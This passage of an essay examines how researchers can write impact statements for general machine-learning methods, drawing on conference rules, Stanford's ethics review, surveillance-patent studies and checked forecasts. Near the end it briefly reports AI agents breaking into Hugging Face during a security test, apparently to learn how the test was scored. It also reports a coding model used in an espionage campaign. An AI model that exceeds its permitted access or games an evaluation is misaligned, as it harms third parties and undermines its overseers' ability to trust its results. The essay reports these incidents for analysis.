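In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, 92% of respondents said that examples of impact statements would have helped them most. Guidelines came second, including on when a statement applies. Several researchers in *That's important, but* also asked for examples and a clear procedure. None of the paper's 20 researchers reported using existing aids such as the Envisioning Cards, a set of prompts for thinking about a technology's long-term effects. Some had wrongly assumed that their university's review board was responsible for catching harms to society.

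Ashurst and colleagues found that authors understood the 2020 task in very different ways. Some considered only immediate effects, such as those within the next six months, and others asked only whether the effects were new. Some wrote about reproducibility instead. A few closely followed the four points suggested in the template. A short statement may therefore be a complete answer to a narrower question than the organisers intended.

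Authors often follow instructions literally. Barnett and colleagues also examined 50 papers from a conference on new musical instruments that requires an ethics statement and suggests covering funding, conflicts of interest and participants' consent. Forty-nine included the statement. Many kept to the exact wording of the guidelines, and few went much beyond funding and how they had recruited people, so there was little discussion of consequences.

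More explicit questions only sometimes produce more informative answers. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) examined NeurIPS papers that used crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. After the conference introduced its checklist in 2021, many more authors disclosed what they had paid, but other disclosures about research ethics did not increase significantly. Authors know what they paid their workers, so they can easily give an informative answer to a clear question about it, but they may still answer vaguely when asked a clear question about the future uses of an optimizer.

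### What the evidence cannot separate

None of these explanations is enough by itself. Not knowing a method's uses cannot explain why so many music researchers wrote nothing. Weak incentives alone cannot explain why authors in Theory opted out over ten times as often as authors in Applications, since the same rejection rules applied to both. Lack of guidance alone cannot explain why the number of statements fell in 2021, when NeurIPS gave authors more guidance than before.

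It is much harder to say how much each one contributes. The organisers had specifically allowed authors to opt out if their papers were very theoretical or general, so the gap between Theory and Applications could come from authors who could not think of a use or from authors who were glad to skip the task. This weakens what looks like the best evidence of real ignorance. The fall in 2021 is also hard to interpret, because the organisers made the statement optional and changed the page limit, the question and the guidance at the same time.

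All three explanations can apply to one person. The industry researchers Deng and colleagues interviewed could not see how product teams would use their work. They also described a lack of support for assessing impact and company cultures that put speed first. Removing only one of these obstacles might have changed little.

None of the studies measured what authors knew when they wrote. Someone who wrote "The consequences are hard to foresee" may have thought about them at length or hardly at all. A conference could learn more by randomly dividing authors who submit general methods into four groups. One group would get good examples, another would be offered a prize for the best statement, a third would get both, and the fourth would get only the usual instructions. Judges who did not know the group assignments would then count the specific, plausible effects in each statement. If authors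 given both the examples and the prize still named no specific effects, ignorance of the uses would be a much more convincing explanation.

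## What an impact statement can say before there is an application

Conferences now give authors more guidance than they did in 2020, but they differ on how much they expect the inventors of a general method to foresee.

### The rules in 2026

In the tenth question on its checklist, NeurIPS asks about a paper's potential impacts on society. Its 2026 template includes guidance for answering, in which NeurIPS says it expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application. NeurIPS says authors should still point out a harmful application if there is "a direct path" to it (the *direct path test*).

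The organisers illustrate the test with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of people. Someone who improves the quality of generative models, which can produce deepfakes, should report that direct path to harm. Someone who develops a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks, such as Muon, need not mention that it could help people train deepfake models faster. The organisers name this harmful use themselves, so the exemption can't depend on nobody being able to foresee it. They seem to think the link is too remote to be worth reporting.

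The template applies the test if "there is" a direct path, whereas a separate page of NeurIPS guidelines, as it stood in April 2026, applies it "if you see" one. An author who never looked for a path could pass the second version. The template's general instructions also allow the answer "N/A" when the relevant information is not available, which would suit an author who thinks a method's uses are still unknown. On the tenth question, however, "N/A" means only that the work has no impact, so that author should answer "No" and explain why.

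ICML requires an impact statement in every paper. If a paper's only consequences are those "well established when advancing the field of machine learning", authors may use a statement that ICML supplies. In it, they say that they aim to advance the field and that their work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encourages authors to consider whether they have more to say, and warns that the statement will be visible if anyone later flags the paper for ethics review.

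A companion page, ICML's *Research Ethics*, asks authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, but doesn't expect them to deal comprehensively with risks from "general-purpose methods being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways". ICML thus lets an optimizer's inventors say little either because everyone already knows the consequences or because nobody can know them.

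ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, borrows heavily from the 2021 NeurIPS checklist in its *Responsible NLP Research checklist*. It also expects many papers to be foundational, but it encourages authors to discuss risks "if they see a path to any positive or negative applications". The path can be indirect, and a beneficial application is enough. Researchers who hope their optimizer will help hospitals train better models have seen such a path, so they should also consider what could go wrong in hospitals. Hecht and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who can promise benefits can also discuss harms.

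| | NeurIPS | ICML | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Checklist answer with a short reason; any discussion can go anywhere in the paper | Separate section in every paper | Checklist answer that points to a discussion in the paper |
| When to discuss harm | There is a direct path to a harmful application | The consequences go beyond the field's well-established ones | The authors see a path to any application, good or bad |
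| A generic optimizer | Need not mention faster training of harmful models | Can probably use the stock statement | Has no exemption, but the checklist only "encourages" discussion |

None of the three conferences treats a weak answer alone as grounds for rejection, although ACL Rolling Review turns away submissions that systematically leave out both the discussion and a justification. NeurIPS's main review criteria for 2026 are quality, clarity, significance and originality. Significance includes whether researchers or practitioners are likely to use the ideas, but none of the criteria covers whether that use would harm anyone.

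### How direct is a direct path?

NeurIPS does not define "direct". The natural way to judge directness is to count the steps other people would still have to take. A better image generator produces the fake picture itself, whereas someone with a better optimizer must still collect data, design a network and train it. This test distinguishes the two official examples but works less well elsewhere.

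An adversarial attack alters an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. The method can be as general as an optimizer. With suitable changes, people could use it against a spam filter, a malware detector or a car's system for reading road signs, and its inventor can't know which they will choose. But any use of the attack makes a classifier fail, and if that classifier protects somebody, its failure may itself be the harm. In its 2023 guidelines for reviewers, NeurIPS warns that a new attack might give "unbalanced power to malicious entities" and expects authors to offer defences, as researchers in computer security usually do.

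A method can be general and still have a direct path to harm. The net effect of an attack on machine-learning models may be unknown, since companies also use attacks to find their own weaknesses before criminals do. But the attack's inventor can still report which kinds of model it fools, how much access an attacker needs and whether any defence works.

The same guidelines give a system that reconstructs a face from recorded speech as an example of research whose core contribution may be inseparable from a questionable application, because the contribution is the reconstruction of faces. Under the 2026 template, authors should consider harms that arise when a technology works correctly, when it gives wrong results and when people misuse it. All three are easy to imagine here. A correct reconstruction could identify someone who called a crime line anonymously, an incorrect one could direct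 suspicion at a stranger, and a stalker could try the system on a voice message. Authors who point out these harms have passed the direct path test. Under the 2023 guidelines, they should also examine critically whether the scientific merits outweigh the potential harms. This judgement about the net effect is more feasible than it is for an optimizer because the application is fixed.

In other papers, the application only serves to illustrate the method. Suppose researchers develop a new way to tell similar-looking categories apart and demonstrate it by sorting photographs of people by ethnicity. NeurIPS recommends replacing a potentially harmful application like this one, and gives bird classification as an extreme example of a substitute. It says authors should still note the potential misuses.

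Replacing the faces with birds has some value. The researchers no longer publish a working ethnicity classifier or imply that sorting people by ethnicity is an ordinary benchmark. They may also avoid a legal question, since ICML reminds authors that the European Union's AI Act bans systems that categorise people by biometric data to infer their race. But the method is unchanged, and anyone with labelled photographs of people could retrain it. A reader who sees only the birds would take it for a generic classifier that needs a warning no more than an optimizer does. If the researchers have already seen it work on faces, they know more than that reader. The need for a warning should therefore depend on what they have learned about the method, since otherwise they could avoid one by changing the dataset.

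The hardest case for the test is a large cut in the cost of training. Suppose a fraudster has $50,000 and wants a voice-cloning model that costs $200,000 to train. An optimizer that saves 5% lowers the cost to $190,000, which is still too much. One that saves 80% lowers it to $40,000. The fraudster has to take the same steps with either optimizer, and the official example exempts both, but only the second lets the fraudster afford the model. It would also let a clinic with $50,000 afford to train a model of the same cost for a useful project.

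A better question is whether the work lets people do something harmful that they could not do before. An author can't list all of these people, but can say what a typical training run used to cost and what it costs now.

The NeurIPS template lists "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML" among the ways to mitigate harm. In the Code of Ethics in its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS also asks researchers to consider whether their work will damage the environment by, among other things, "increasing societal consumption". More efficient training could mitigate harm or increase consumption, so an author who has achieved a large efficiency gain has good reason to discuss it despite the exemption.

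### What authors could write instead

In 2020, Ashurst and several co-authors wrote a guide for NeurIPS authors that describes research as an "impact stack", with theory and general methods towards the bottom, and applications and their effects on people towards the top. In the benefits office example, the layers from bottom to top are Muon, the Portuguese language model, the product that summarises letters, and the council's decisions.

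The inventors of Muon can't foresee how the council will use a language model, but they can describe how Muon is likely to affect the developers who train one. Given the comparisons with AdamW, they could write that developers with a fixed amount of data should get a better model, but that developers who lack the resources for careful tuning may not. The developers of the language model could then describe what their model does badly, and each group that builds on it could do the same for its own product. However, each group can leave the difficult part to the next one. A harm that arises only from a combination of problems at different stages, such as a model's errors with legal terms and a clerk's lack of time, may not appear in any statement.

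A second approach is to write *conditional statements*, of the form "if Y uses this for X without Z, expect W". Without knowing whether any police force will use their program, the developers of the face matcher described earlier could write: "If police use this program to compare 100,000 passers-by with a list of 1,000 people, without making it stricter, expect about 1,000 false matches a day." In terms of the earlier formula for net effect, a conditional statement gives information about v, the effect of one instance of a use, but not about n, the amount of that use. It would therefore still be useful even if the middle claim were true.

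Conditional statements can also be uninformative. "If criminals use this method, crime is likely to result" is true of nearly any method. One check is to replace the method's name with an older method's. If the sentence is still as true and informative, it isn't specific to the new method. A statement can also omit a condition it depends on. The face-matching warning, for instance, should add that it relies on the error rate measured on phones.

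Authors can also state the intended use of their work. A *model card* is a short document, published with a trained model, that normally describes how the developers tested the model, which tasks and users they had in mind, and which uses they advise against. NeurIPS lists model cards among its suggested templates, and asks researchers who release data or models to provide licences that state the intended use and limitations. ACL Rolling Review asks researchers to specify the intended use of anything they create, and to check that this use is compatible with the terms on which they obtained their data. For example, a dataset built from material supplied only for research should itself be used only for research.

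Stating an intended use works better for models than for methods. For an optimizer, the entry would be "training neural networks", which is too broad to help a reader. It would be more useful for its inventors to list the network sizes and kinds of data they tested it on, and where it failed. Intended use is also a poor guide to actual use. Redmon did not design his vision algorithm for drones, but the military was interested in it anyway, and a line in a model card would not have prevented that. A licence that restricts use can at least give the developers grounds for complaint.

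### Three statements for one optimizer

Kestrel is a hypothetical optimizer. In its inventors' tests, it trains large language models to the same quality as AdamW with 40% less computation, but saves none on small networks. On image classification, its average accuracy equals AdamW's, but on the rarest tenth of the categories its accuracy is 64%, compared with 71% for AdamW.

Under ICML's rules, the inventors could probably use the stock statement that they aim to advance machine learning and that none of the many potential consequences of their work needs highlighting.

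They could instead write a generic list of harms:

> Kestrel could help people train models for medicine, education and science, but also for disinformation, surveillance or discrimination. Training large models uses a lot of energy. We urge practitioners to use Kestrel responsibly.

Or they could write a conditional statement:

> A team that uses Kestrel to train a classifier that affects people, and checks only its average accuracy, can expect more mistakes on unusual cases than with AdamW. In our tests, accuracy on the rarest tenth of categories fell from 71% to 64%. A developer who uses it to train a large language model can expect the same quality with about 40% less computing. We found no saving on small networks, so groups that train only those should not expect to gain. We do not know which uses will be most common.

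Suppose an engineer reads these statements while choosing an optimizer for a program that sorts benefit letters by type. The engineer learns nothing about the optimizer from the stock statement, and cannot tell whether Kestrel's inventors looked for problems and found none or never looked. The generic list is longer but hardly more helpful, because every sentence in it would still be true if "Kestrel" were replaced with "AdamW". It might inform someone who didn't know that people use AI for disinformation, but most readers of an optimizer paper already know this.

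If 500 of the 10,000 letters that arrive each year are of unusual types, and the program is as accurate on them as it was in the tests, it will misfile about 180 of them if trained with Kestrel and about 145 if trained with AdamW. The tests used pictures, so the gap may be smaller, larger or absent for letters. But because of the conditional statement, the engineer knows to measure the gap before the council relies on the program, and might keep AdamW for this job.

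The statement also has drawbacks. The inventors had to measure accuracy on rare categories, which they might not otherwise have done, and they have drawn attention to a flaw. They have left out disinformation and surveillance, which may matter far more than misfiled letters. I still prefer it to the list, because readers can learn about the general dangers of AI elsewhere, but only people who have tested Kestrel can tell them about the rare categories.

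ICML's stock statement is defensible for a method with no such peculiarity, because readers would soon skip the generic list if every optimizer paper carried it. Adding one sentence, such as "We compared accuracy on rare categories and found no difference from AdamW," would make the stock statement more informative by letting the engineer know that someone had checked.

### Stanford's review before funding

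Conferences review papers only after the research is finished. Stanford University tried asking about consequences before funding the work. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year of the university's Ethics and Society Review, which they designed and ran. Researchers applying to a large AI funding programme had to submit a statement, usually a page or more, with their proposal, and received no money until they had completed the review.

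The statement had two parts. Applicants first described the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then proposed principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explained how their own design followed them. Applicants were prompted to imagine that someone else builds on the work, or that a company outside their control replicates it. The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

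This prompt suits general methods better than a request to predict uses, because one principle can cover a whole class of uses. One of its examples is the principle that researchers should audit any healthcare algorithm for risks to under-represented groups. Such a principle supplies the "without Z" part of a conditional statement.

At least two academics read each proposal. They came from a panel that included philosophers, sociologists, doctors and computer scientists, and could recommend funding at once or ask for a response first. The case closest to a general method was a project on models for remote sensing, the analysis of data collected from a distance, such as by satellite. The applicants intended the models for sustainability work but warned that authoritarian states might use them for mass surveillance. They considered the added risk small because such states could already collect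 the data they needed. The panel answered that naming a misuse "does not carry teeth", and suggested finding out how people in each area were already being surveyed. It wanted evidence about n₀ in the earlier formula, the amount of surveillance there would be without the project.

The review covered 41 proposals, six large and 35 small. The panel asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and in the end supported every proposal. On 26 of the small projects, panellists raised issues the applicants had not mentioned. Researchers from 23 of those projects answered a survey, and 58% of respondents said the process had influenced the design of their research. All were willing to go through it again, although some only if required.

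The interviews suggest a more modest effect. Of 16 researchers, four could name something concrete they had changed, including one who was thinking of making privacy the main question of a project on buildings. Six expected the review to influence work that had barely begun. Five saw no effect, and one had already collected the data that worried the panel.

These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group and no record of what the researchers thought beforehand, and a few participants had chosen this funding partly because of the review. A third of the small projects did not answer the survey. The new issues the panel raised are stronger evidence because they do not depend on anybody's opinion of the review, but nobody has shown that those issues would have caused harm. Most of the projects described already had a purpose, such as tutoring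 students or sensing stress at work, so the review may be less productive for a method without a specific use, such as an optimizer.

The process helped researchers find risks and plan safeguards, but it did not settle whether a project would do more good than harm. One medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped in deciding "whether the positives outweigh the negatives".

### Speculation by people untrained for it

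Some critics doubt that machine-learning researchers should write about society at all. Jessica Hullman, in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), argues that their training is in technical problems and that they gain little by being candid. Hullman, who worked on the studies led by Nanayakkara, found many of the 2020 statements fairly vacuous, mentioning privacy or fairness but engaging little with existing research. Hullman also sees a contradiction in the requirement, which assumes both that the consequences are hard enough to need careful reflection and that people who have never considered them will describe them well.

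Nanayakkara replied that the requirement assumes authors are uniquely placed to comment on potential harms before anyone deploys their work. Hullman partly agreed, because authors understand the details better than most critics, but thought the assumption overlooked authors' lack of training and incentives.

Both have a point, because an impact statement calls for two kinds of knowledge. Kestrel's inventors are well qualified to report that its accuracy falls on rare categories, but poorly qualified to predict how being wrongly refused a benefit affects a family. A conditional statement lets them report the loss of accuracy themselves and cite somebody else on the effect on families.

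Hullman similarly proposes that authors discuss impacts alongside related research and cite work by people who study the harms, adding their own thoughts only where that work leaves a gap. Researchers already know how to write a related-work section and what happens if they omit an important source. They also tend to write it early, when they may still be able to change the research.

One reader commented on the post that this would make things worse. Hurried authors would copy the same few critical papers from one another, whatever their quality, and scholars would compete to write the one everyone cites. The reader argued that empty statements at least only waste time. The objection is persuasive for a method like Muon, for which there may be no relevant critical work, but weaker for face recognition, where there is plenty.

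Candour can also be risky for the author. In an earlier post, *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment*, Hullman noticed that reviewers could learn of a problem from the impact statement and then flag the paper on ethical grounds. An author who privately knew of a danger would be slightly safer not mentioning it. Kestrel's inventors would face the same temptation, and a conference that wants conditional statements would have to make sure reviewers don't punish authors for writing them.

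The Stanford review gives some support to Hullman's doubts, since panellists found issues that researchers had not mentioned in about three quarters of the small projects. But people who study society can also make mistakes when they lack technical knowledge. The panel asked one earth scientist how the project would share its findings on sea level with nearby indigenous communities. The researcher explained that living close to an ice sheet does not make a community more exposed to the sea-level rise caused by its melting, and the panel dropped the question.

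## Whether likely uses can be foreseen

The first main objection to the argument from application is that authors often know something about the mix of a method's uses, even if they don't know it exactly. Insurers are in a similar position. They cannot tell which houses in a town will burn down next year, but they have a fair idea of how many will, and they charge more to insure thatched ones. If the objection is right, the strong claim that nobody can say anything useful before the applications are known is false.

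The middle claim may also be false, depending on how precisely uses can be foreseen. In the earlier invented example, a method did more good than harm unless fraud exceeded about 4% of its uses. A forecaster who was confident that fraud would make up between 1% and 3% of uses would know that the average effect per use lies between +0.8 and +2.2, so the method is good on balance. With a range of 1% to 8%, the average effect could be anywhere from −2.7 to +2.2, so the forecaster could not tell whether the method is good on balance but would still know to monitor it for fraud.

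### What gets cheaper, and for whom

One way to foresee how a technique will be used is to ask what it makes easier and who could not do it before. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) reasoned this way about AI-based attacks in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, when they knew of no publicly documented case.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) starts from general properties of AI systems. A system is *efficient* if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could. It is *scalable* if extra computing power or extra copies let it do the task many more times. Software also spreads quickly, and other people often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks. From these properties the paper concludes that, for any attack that takes skilled labour, more people can carry it out, existing attackers can do so more often, and they can target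 victims who previously weren't worth the effort.

The third change, that more people become worth targeting, is the least obvious. Brundage and colleagues' main example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster sends a message tailored to one victim, often posing as a friend or colleague. The fraudster has to choose the victim, research the victim's contacts and write something believable. Suppose, with invented figures, that this takes $40 of labour and works one time in 50. It is profitable only if each success brings in more than $2,000. If a language model cuts the cost to 10 cents, each success needs to bring in only more than $5, so people with almost nothing in the bank become targets. Brundage and colleagues add that the fraudster may no longer need to speak the victim's language.

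The same reasoning applies to good uses. A charity that helps people appeal against benefit decisions also spends its money on skilled writing and turns away cases that would take too long.

This approach works best for a technique that replaces a recognisable kind of labour. An optimizer, by contrast, makes training cheaper, so its inventors would have to ask what else becomes cheaper as a result, and perhaps repeat the question, with less certainty at each step. Forecasting use from a fall in cost also requires an estimate of how many people want to do the thing that has become cheaper.

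### What became of similar work

The other route is to look at what people did with earlier research of the same kind. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) did this for computer vision, the part of AI that interprets images and video. *Nature* published the study in 2025.

The researchers collected the papers presented between 1990 and 2020 at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, the field's most influential meeting, and every patent they could find that cited one. This gave them more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents. Over 99% of the citations in their data source were genuine, but the source included only about 78% of those that existed.

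Six researchers from inside and outside computer vision then read every line and figure of 100 papers and 100 patents citing them. They recorded the most specific kind of human data that each document aimed to extract. Half of the documents had more than one reader, and the readers discussed any disagreement until they reached a consensus.

| Most specific target | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
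| Parts of the body, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies, such as people walking or shopping | 36% | 38% |
| Human spaces, such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other socially revealing data | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified, such as "objects" or "images" | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to 90% of papers and 86% of patents, the figures that Nature Asia (2025) gave in its press release on the published version.

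To cover the whole collection, the researchers listed words that indicate surveillance. They tested each word by reading ten randomly chosen patents that contained it, and discarded ambiguous words such as "store", which can mean a shop but usually refers to computer memory. They counted any patent with at least one of the remaining words as a surveillance patent.

Among papers cited by patents, the share cited by at least one surveillance patent rose from 50% for papers from the 1990s to 79% for those from the 2010s. Patents also cited far more papers from the later decade, so the number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold, from roughly 330 to 1,840. The pattern was widespread. Among subfields with at least ten papers cited in patents, 69% had most of those papers cited in surveillance patents, as did 74% of institutions and 83% of countries.

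An author who presented a new object-recognition method in the 2010s did not know which company would adopt it. But the author could have learned from figures like these that, if any patents followed, at least one would probably involve observing people or the places where they live and work.

Some authors who wrote about "objects" already had people in mind. One paper that Kalluri and colleagues read never mentions humans in its text, but the small print in its first figure includes the classes "person" and "person sitting". In another, "objects" explicitly includes body parts. Myra Cheng, one of the researchers who worked with Kalluri, argues in 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that referring to people as objects makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people. This wording also makes a method's uses look less foreseeable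 than they are.

### Patents, products and the meaning of surveillance

A patent doesn't show that a technology has been deployed, since companies patent many things they never build and often list every use they can think of to make the patent as broad as possible. Kalluri and colleagues reply that patents are inventors' own accounts of what their technology is for, written to professional standards, so the uses in them can't be dismissed as accidents or the work of a few bad actors. They think their figures may be too low, because research can contribute to surveillance even when the details are missing or obscured. CSET's *Surveillance in the CV Literature* similarly points out that published research leaves out classified work and much of what industry does.

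Their reply is convincing about what inventors intend, but the number of patents still doesn't measure how many cameras are in use, because one patent may never be used while another is used in many shops. The researchers also cite a principle from the study of surveillance, that the mere possibility of being watched can make people afraid and lead them to censor themselves. This is plausible for a visible camera, but much less so for a patent the public has never heard of.

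The other common complaint is that their definition of surveillance is too broad, because it covers gathering, extracting or attending to any data that someone could connect to other people. A car braking for a pedestrian would count as surveillance, and so would a robot mapping a kitchen. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines "visual surveillance research" more narrowly as work on algorithms, such as face recognition, that people could use to monitor individuals or groups. It adds that these algorithms often have benign commercial uses, such as tagging friends in photographs.

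Kalluri and colleagues reply that the supposedly harmless kinds of data extraction are just as intrusive, but in different ways. In a statement from Trinity College Dublin, Abeba Birhane, another of the researchers, rejected the common view that only a small part of the field is harmful and said they had found "pervasive and normalised surveillance". I don't think this answers the complaint. The researchers themselves say it also matters whether the data stay with the person they describe and what somebody does with them, but their percentages reflect neither, so a phone that unlocks for its owner and a police camera network both fall in the first row of the table.

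Readers can use the same table to calculate the share under a narrower definition. Leaving out rooms and streets reduces it to 71% of papers and 65% of patents, and counting only parts of the body reduces it to 35% and 27%.

The trend is less certain than the percentages. A paper counts if even one of the patents citing it contains a listed word, so the share can rise just because each paper is cited by more patents. If half of all patents were about surveillance in both decades, a paper with one citing patent would have a 50% chance of counting, and a paper with two would have a 75% chance. But words in the papers' titles also shifted from ones such as "edge" and "surfaces" to ones such as "person" and "action", which suggests that at least part of the trend is real.

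### Two forecasts, checked in 2026

Patents show what people planned to do with research. To test how well experts foresee actual uses, we need forecasts old enough to check. Two of the most detailed are the report by Brundage and colleagues and the impact section of the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). GPT-3 was a language model that could attempt a new task from a short instruction or a few examples, so its uses were especially hard for its makers to foresee.

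Brown and colleagues listed benefits including code and prose completion, help with grammar, and better answers from search engines. They listed misuses including misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and government processes, and fraudulent academic essays. They also studied who might misuse the model. OpenAI had been watching online forums where fraudsters talk, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) had reported discussion of misusing GPT-2, the previous model, but no large-scale misuse. A year later, Brown and colleagues still knew of no successful attempt. Their explanation was that the models were too unreliable, since somebody still has to read everything a propaganda bot produces if it writes nonsense 1% of the time. They expected skilled attackers to become more interested once models were more consistent and easier to steer.

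Brundage and colleagues considered technologies that existed or were plausible within five years, and illustrated them with short scenarios that they said were not definitive forecasts. That period ended in early 2023, so a check in late 2026 allows more than three extra years for the uses they described to emerge. It therefore tests whether they foresaw the right kinds of use, not when those uses would appear.

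| Prediction | Made by | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Students will use models to cheat on essays | Brown and colleagues | Borne out |
| More reliable models will attract skilled attackers | Brown and colleagues | Borne out |
| Models will help people write code | Brown and colleagues | Borne out |
| Criminals will impersonate people with synthetic voices and video | Brundage and colleagues | Borne out |
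| AI will speed up the discovery of software flaws | Brundage and colleagues | Borne out |
| Attackers will crash self-driving cars by altering road signs | Brundage and colleagues | Not borne out as a known form of crime |
| Assassins will use commercial service robots | Brundage and colleagues | Not borne out as a known form of crime |
| Models could increase misinformation | Brown and colleagues | Too vague: no amount or date |
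| Attacks will be more effective and harder to trace | Brundage and colleagues | Too vague: no starting level to compare with |

The evidence that students cheat with AI is unusually direct. A Guardian survey of British universities in June 2025 found almost 7,000 proven cases involving AI in the 2023–24 academic year, or about 5 for every 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. Proven cases are surely a small part of the total.

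*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the clearest case involving skilled attackers. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's coding tool against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. The model did most of the work, but it sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. Unreliability was still an obstacle, as Brown and colleagues had reasoned, but it was no longer enough to deter the attackers.

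Brundage and colleagues suggested that a program might eventually pose as another person in a video chat. In 2024 CNN reported that a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup had paid about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other coworkers.

Their prediction about software flaws also came true, but the effect on the public is harder to judge. More than 100,000 vulnerabilities were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too. On the other hand, defenders can repair a flaw only after somebody finds it. Brundage and colleagues foresaw both the attack and the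 defence, but did not say for certain which would prevail.

The case Anthropic described also complicates the expectation that attacks would become harder to trace, because the attackers used a model that ran on the company's own computers, where its staff could investigate the accounts. One case cannot settle the matter, especially as the public learns only about attackers who were caught.

### What the forecasters left out

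Both groups concentrated on people with bad intentions, and Brown and colleagues also discussed bias at length. They tested 388 occupations, for example, and found that GPT-3 was more likely to follow 83% of them with a word for a man than a word for a woman. Neither group discussed in detail what happens when an honest person believes a false answer.

*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) analyses cases from a public database of AI incidents. Unreliable models were involved in more than half of the cases, and irresponsible use, unintended use or overreliance in 30.9%, with some cases in both groups. These are shares of reported incidents, so they don't measure how often AI systems fail. They do suggest that a list of possible malicious users is a poor guide to what goes wrong.

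This omission was avoidable, because the risk could be identified without knowing which hospital or law firm would use a model. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a catalogue published the year after the GPT-3 paper, has a separate category for people believing a model's false statements, with medicine and law as examples.

Other omissions were deliberate. Brundage and colleagues excluded mass unemployment, races between competing companies, and unintended harm by AI systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The evaluator METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Neither forecast covers that incident, because no person set out to attack the platform. Brown and colleagues did discuss energy, but mainly the amount needed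 to train the model and to generate a page of text, not the total needed if a billion people wanted pages.

The two forecasts are therefore better evidence against the strong claim than against the middle one. Both groups named several real uses years ahead, including some that were rare or unknown at the time, but neither gave amounts. They also had an advantage over the inventors of an optimizer, because they started with abilities, such as writing text and imitating voices, that are already close to a use. A long list of possibilities also tends to look good in hindsight, because readers remember the items that came true.

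### Failures of imagination

If experts leave out whole categories, they could next try a better way of making the list. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) takes its title from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who distinguished two kinds of failure. In a failure of nerve, people refuse to believe that something new is possible. In a failure of imagination, their picture of the future is too limited. Boyarskaya and colleagues think AI researchers now suffer mostly from failures of imagination.

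One study examined the impact statements in 35 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2020. Some authors counted only benefits to companies and governments, treated harm as something that happens in wars and disasters, or assumed that users might have bad intentions but developers never would. One team was certain that a failure of its method would confuse some engineers but have no ethical or social consequences. Others did better, including one team that noticed its work might take income from people paid online to label data.

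Boyarskaya and colleagues also give an example of a general tool being put to a use its makers did not plan. Developers built sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a text is positive or negative, to sort product reviews. Other people later used them to predict suicidal intent. Missing a sign of suicidal intent may lead to a death, so errors are far more serious in this use than in sorting reviews. The developers could hardly have predicted this use, but they could have reported that they had tested the classifiers only on reviews.

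As a remedy, Boyarskaya and colleagues suggest thinking about three things in turn. The first is everyone a system affects, including people who never use it, such as academics whom students rate online. The second is what the system allows each of these people to do, for instance whether they can correct or avoid it. The third is how harm would come about: what a person would lose, how quickly, and whether the harm would come from the system's result or from the way the system reached it.

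Someone who applied this exercise to the program that summarises benefit letters would soon think of the applicant's relatives, whose illnesses and debts may appear in the letter without their consent. They would probably also notice that the applicant cannot see or correct the summary. Boyarskaya and colleagues offer these prompts as a starting point, but did not test whether people who use them foresee more. They also warn that even well-researched checklists may limit the imagination, because checklists tend to be general and often ignore differences between technologies, applications and the people affected.

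### Asking more people

Another remedy is to ask people outside the laboratory. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023) describes a large scenario-writing exercise about generative AI in the news. In such an exercise, the organisers describe a technology and ask each participant to write a short story about life with it some years from now. They then sort the consequences that appear in the stories. The argument for involving a varied group is that experts' foresight tends to be biased and that different people find different impacts.

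*My Future with My Chatbot* (2024) provides some evidence for this. Citizens wrote scenarios about personal chatbots, and those who had at least sometimes experienced discrimination were less likely to describe desirable effects. But people of colour more often described benefits to individuals, while white respondents described more undesirable effects. This difference remained after the researchers accounted for education, income and interest in AI. The result surprised the researchers, since AI systems have often discriminated against people of colour.

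Their surprise is a good argument for the method, because researchers who had tried to guess what each group would say would have guessed wrong. But the difference between groups shows only that a wider group produces a different list, which may not be more accurate. To find out, somebody would have to return to the stories in ten years and count which parts came true.

Scenario writing also needs something participants can picture. Most people can imagine a chatbot that remembers their birthday, but very few could write a story about an optimizer. People could instead write about a world in which any small business can afford to train its own model.

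### Asking a language model

A language model can also generate as many possible uses as requested. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) introduces an assistant for people who create applications by writing prompts, which are plain-language instructions to a language model. Many of these people are designers, writers or lawyers with no training in AI.

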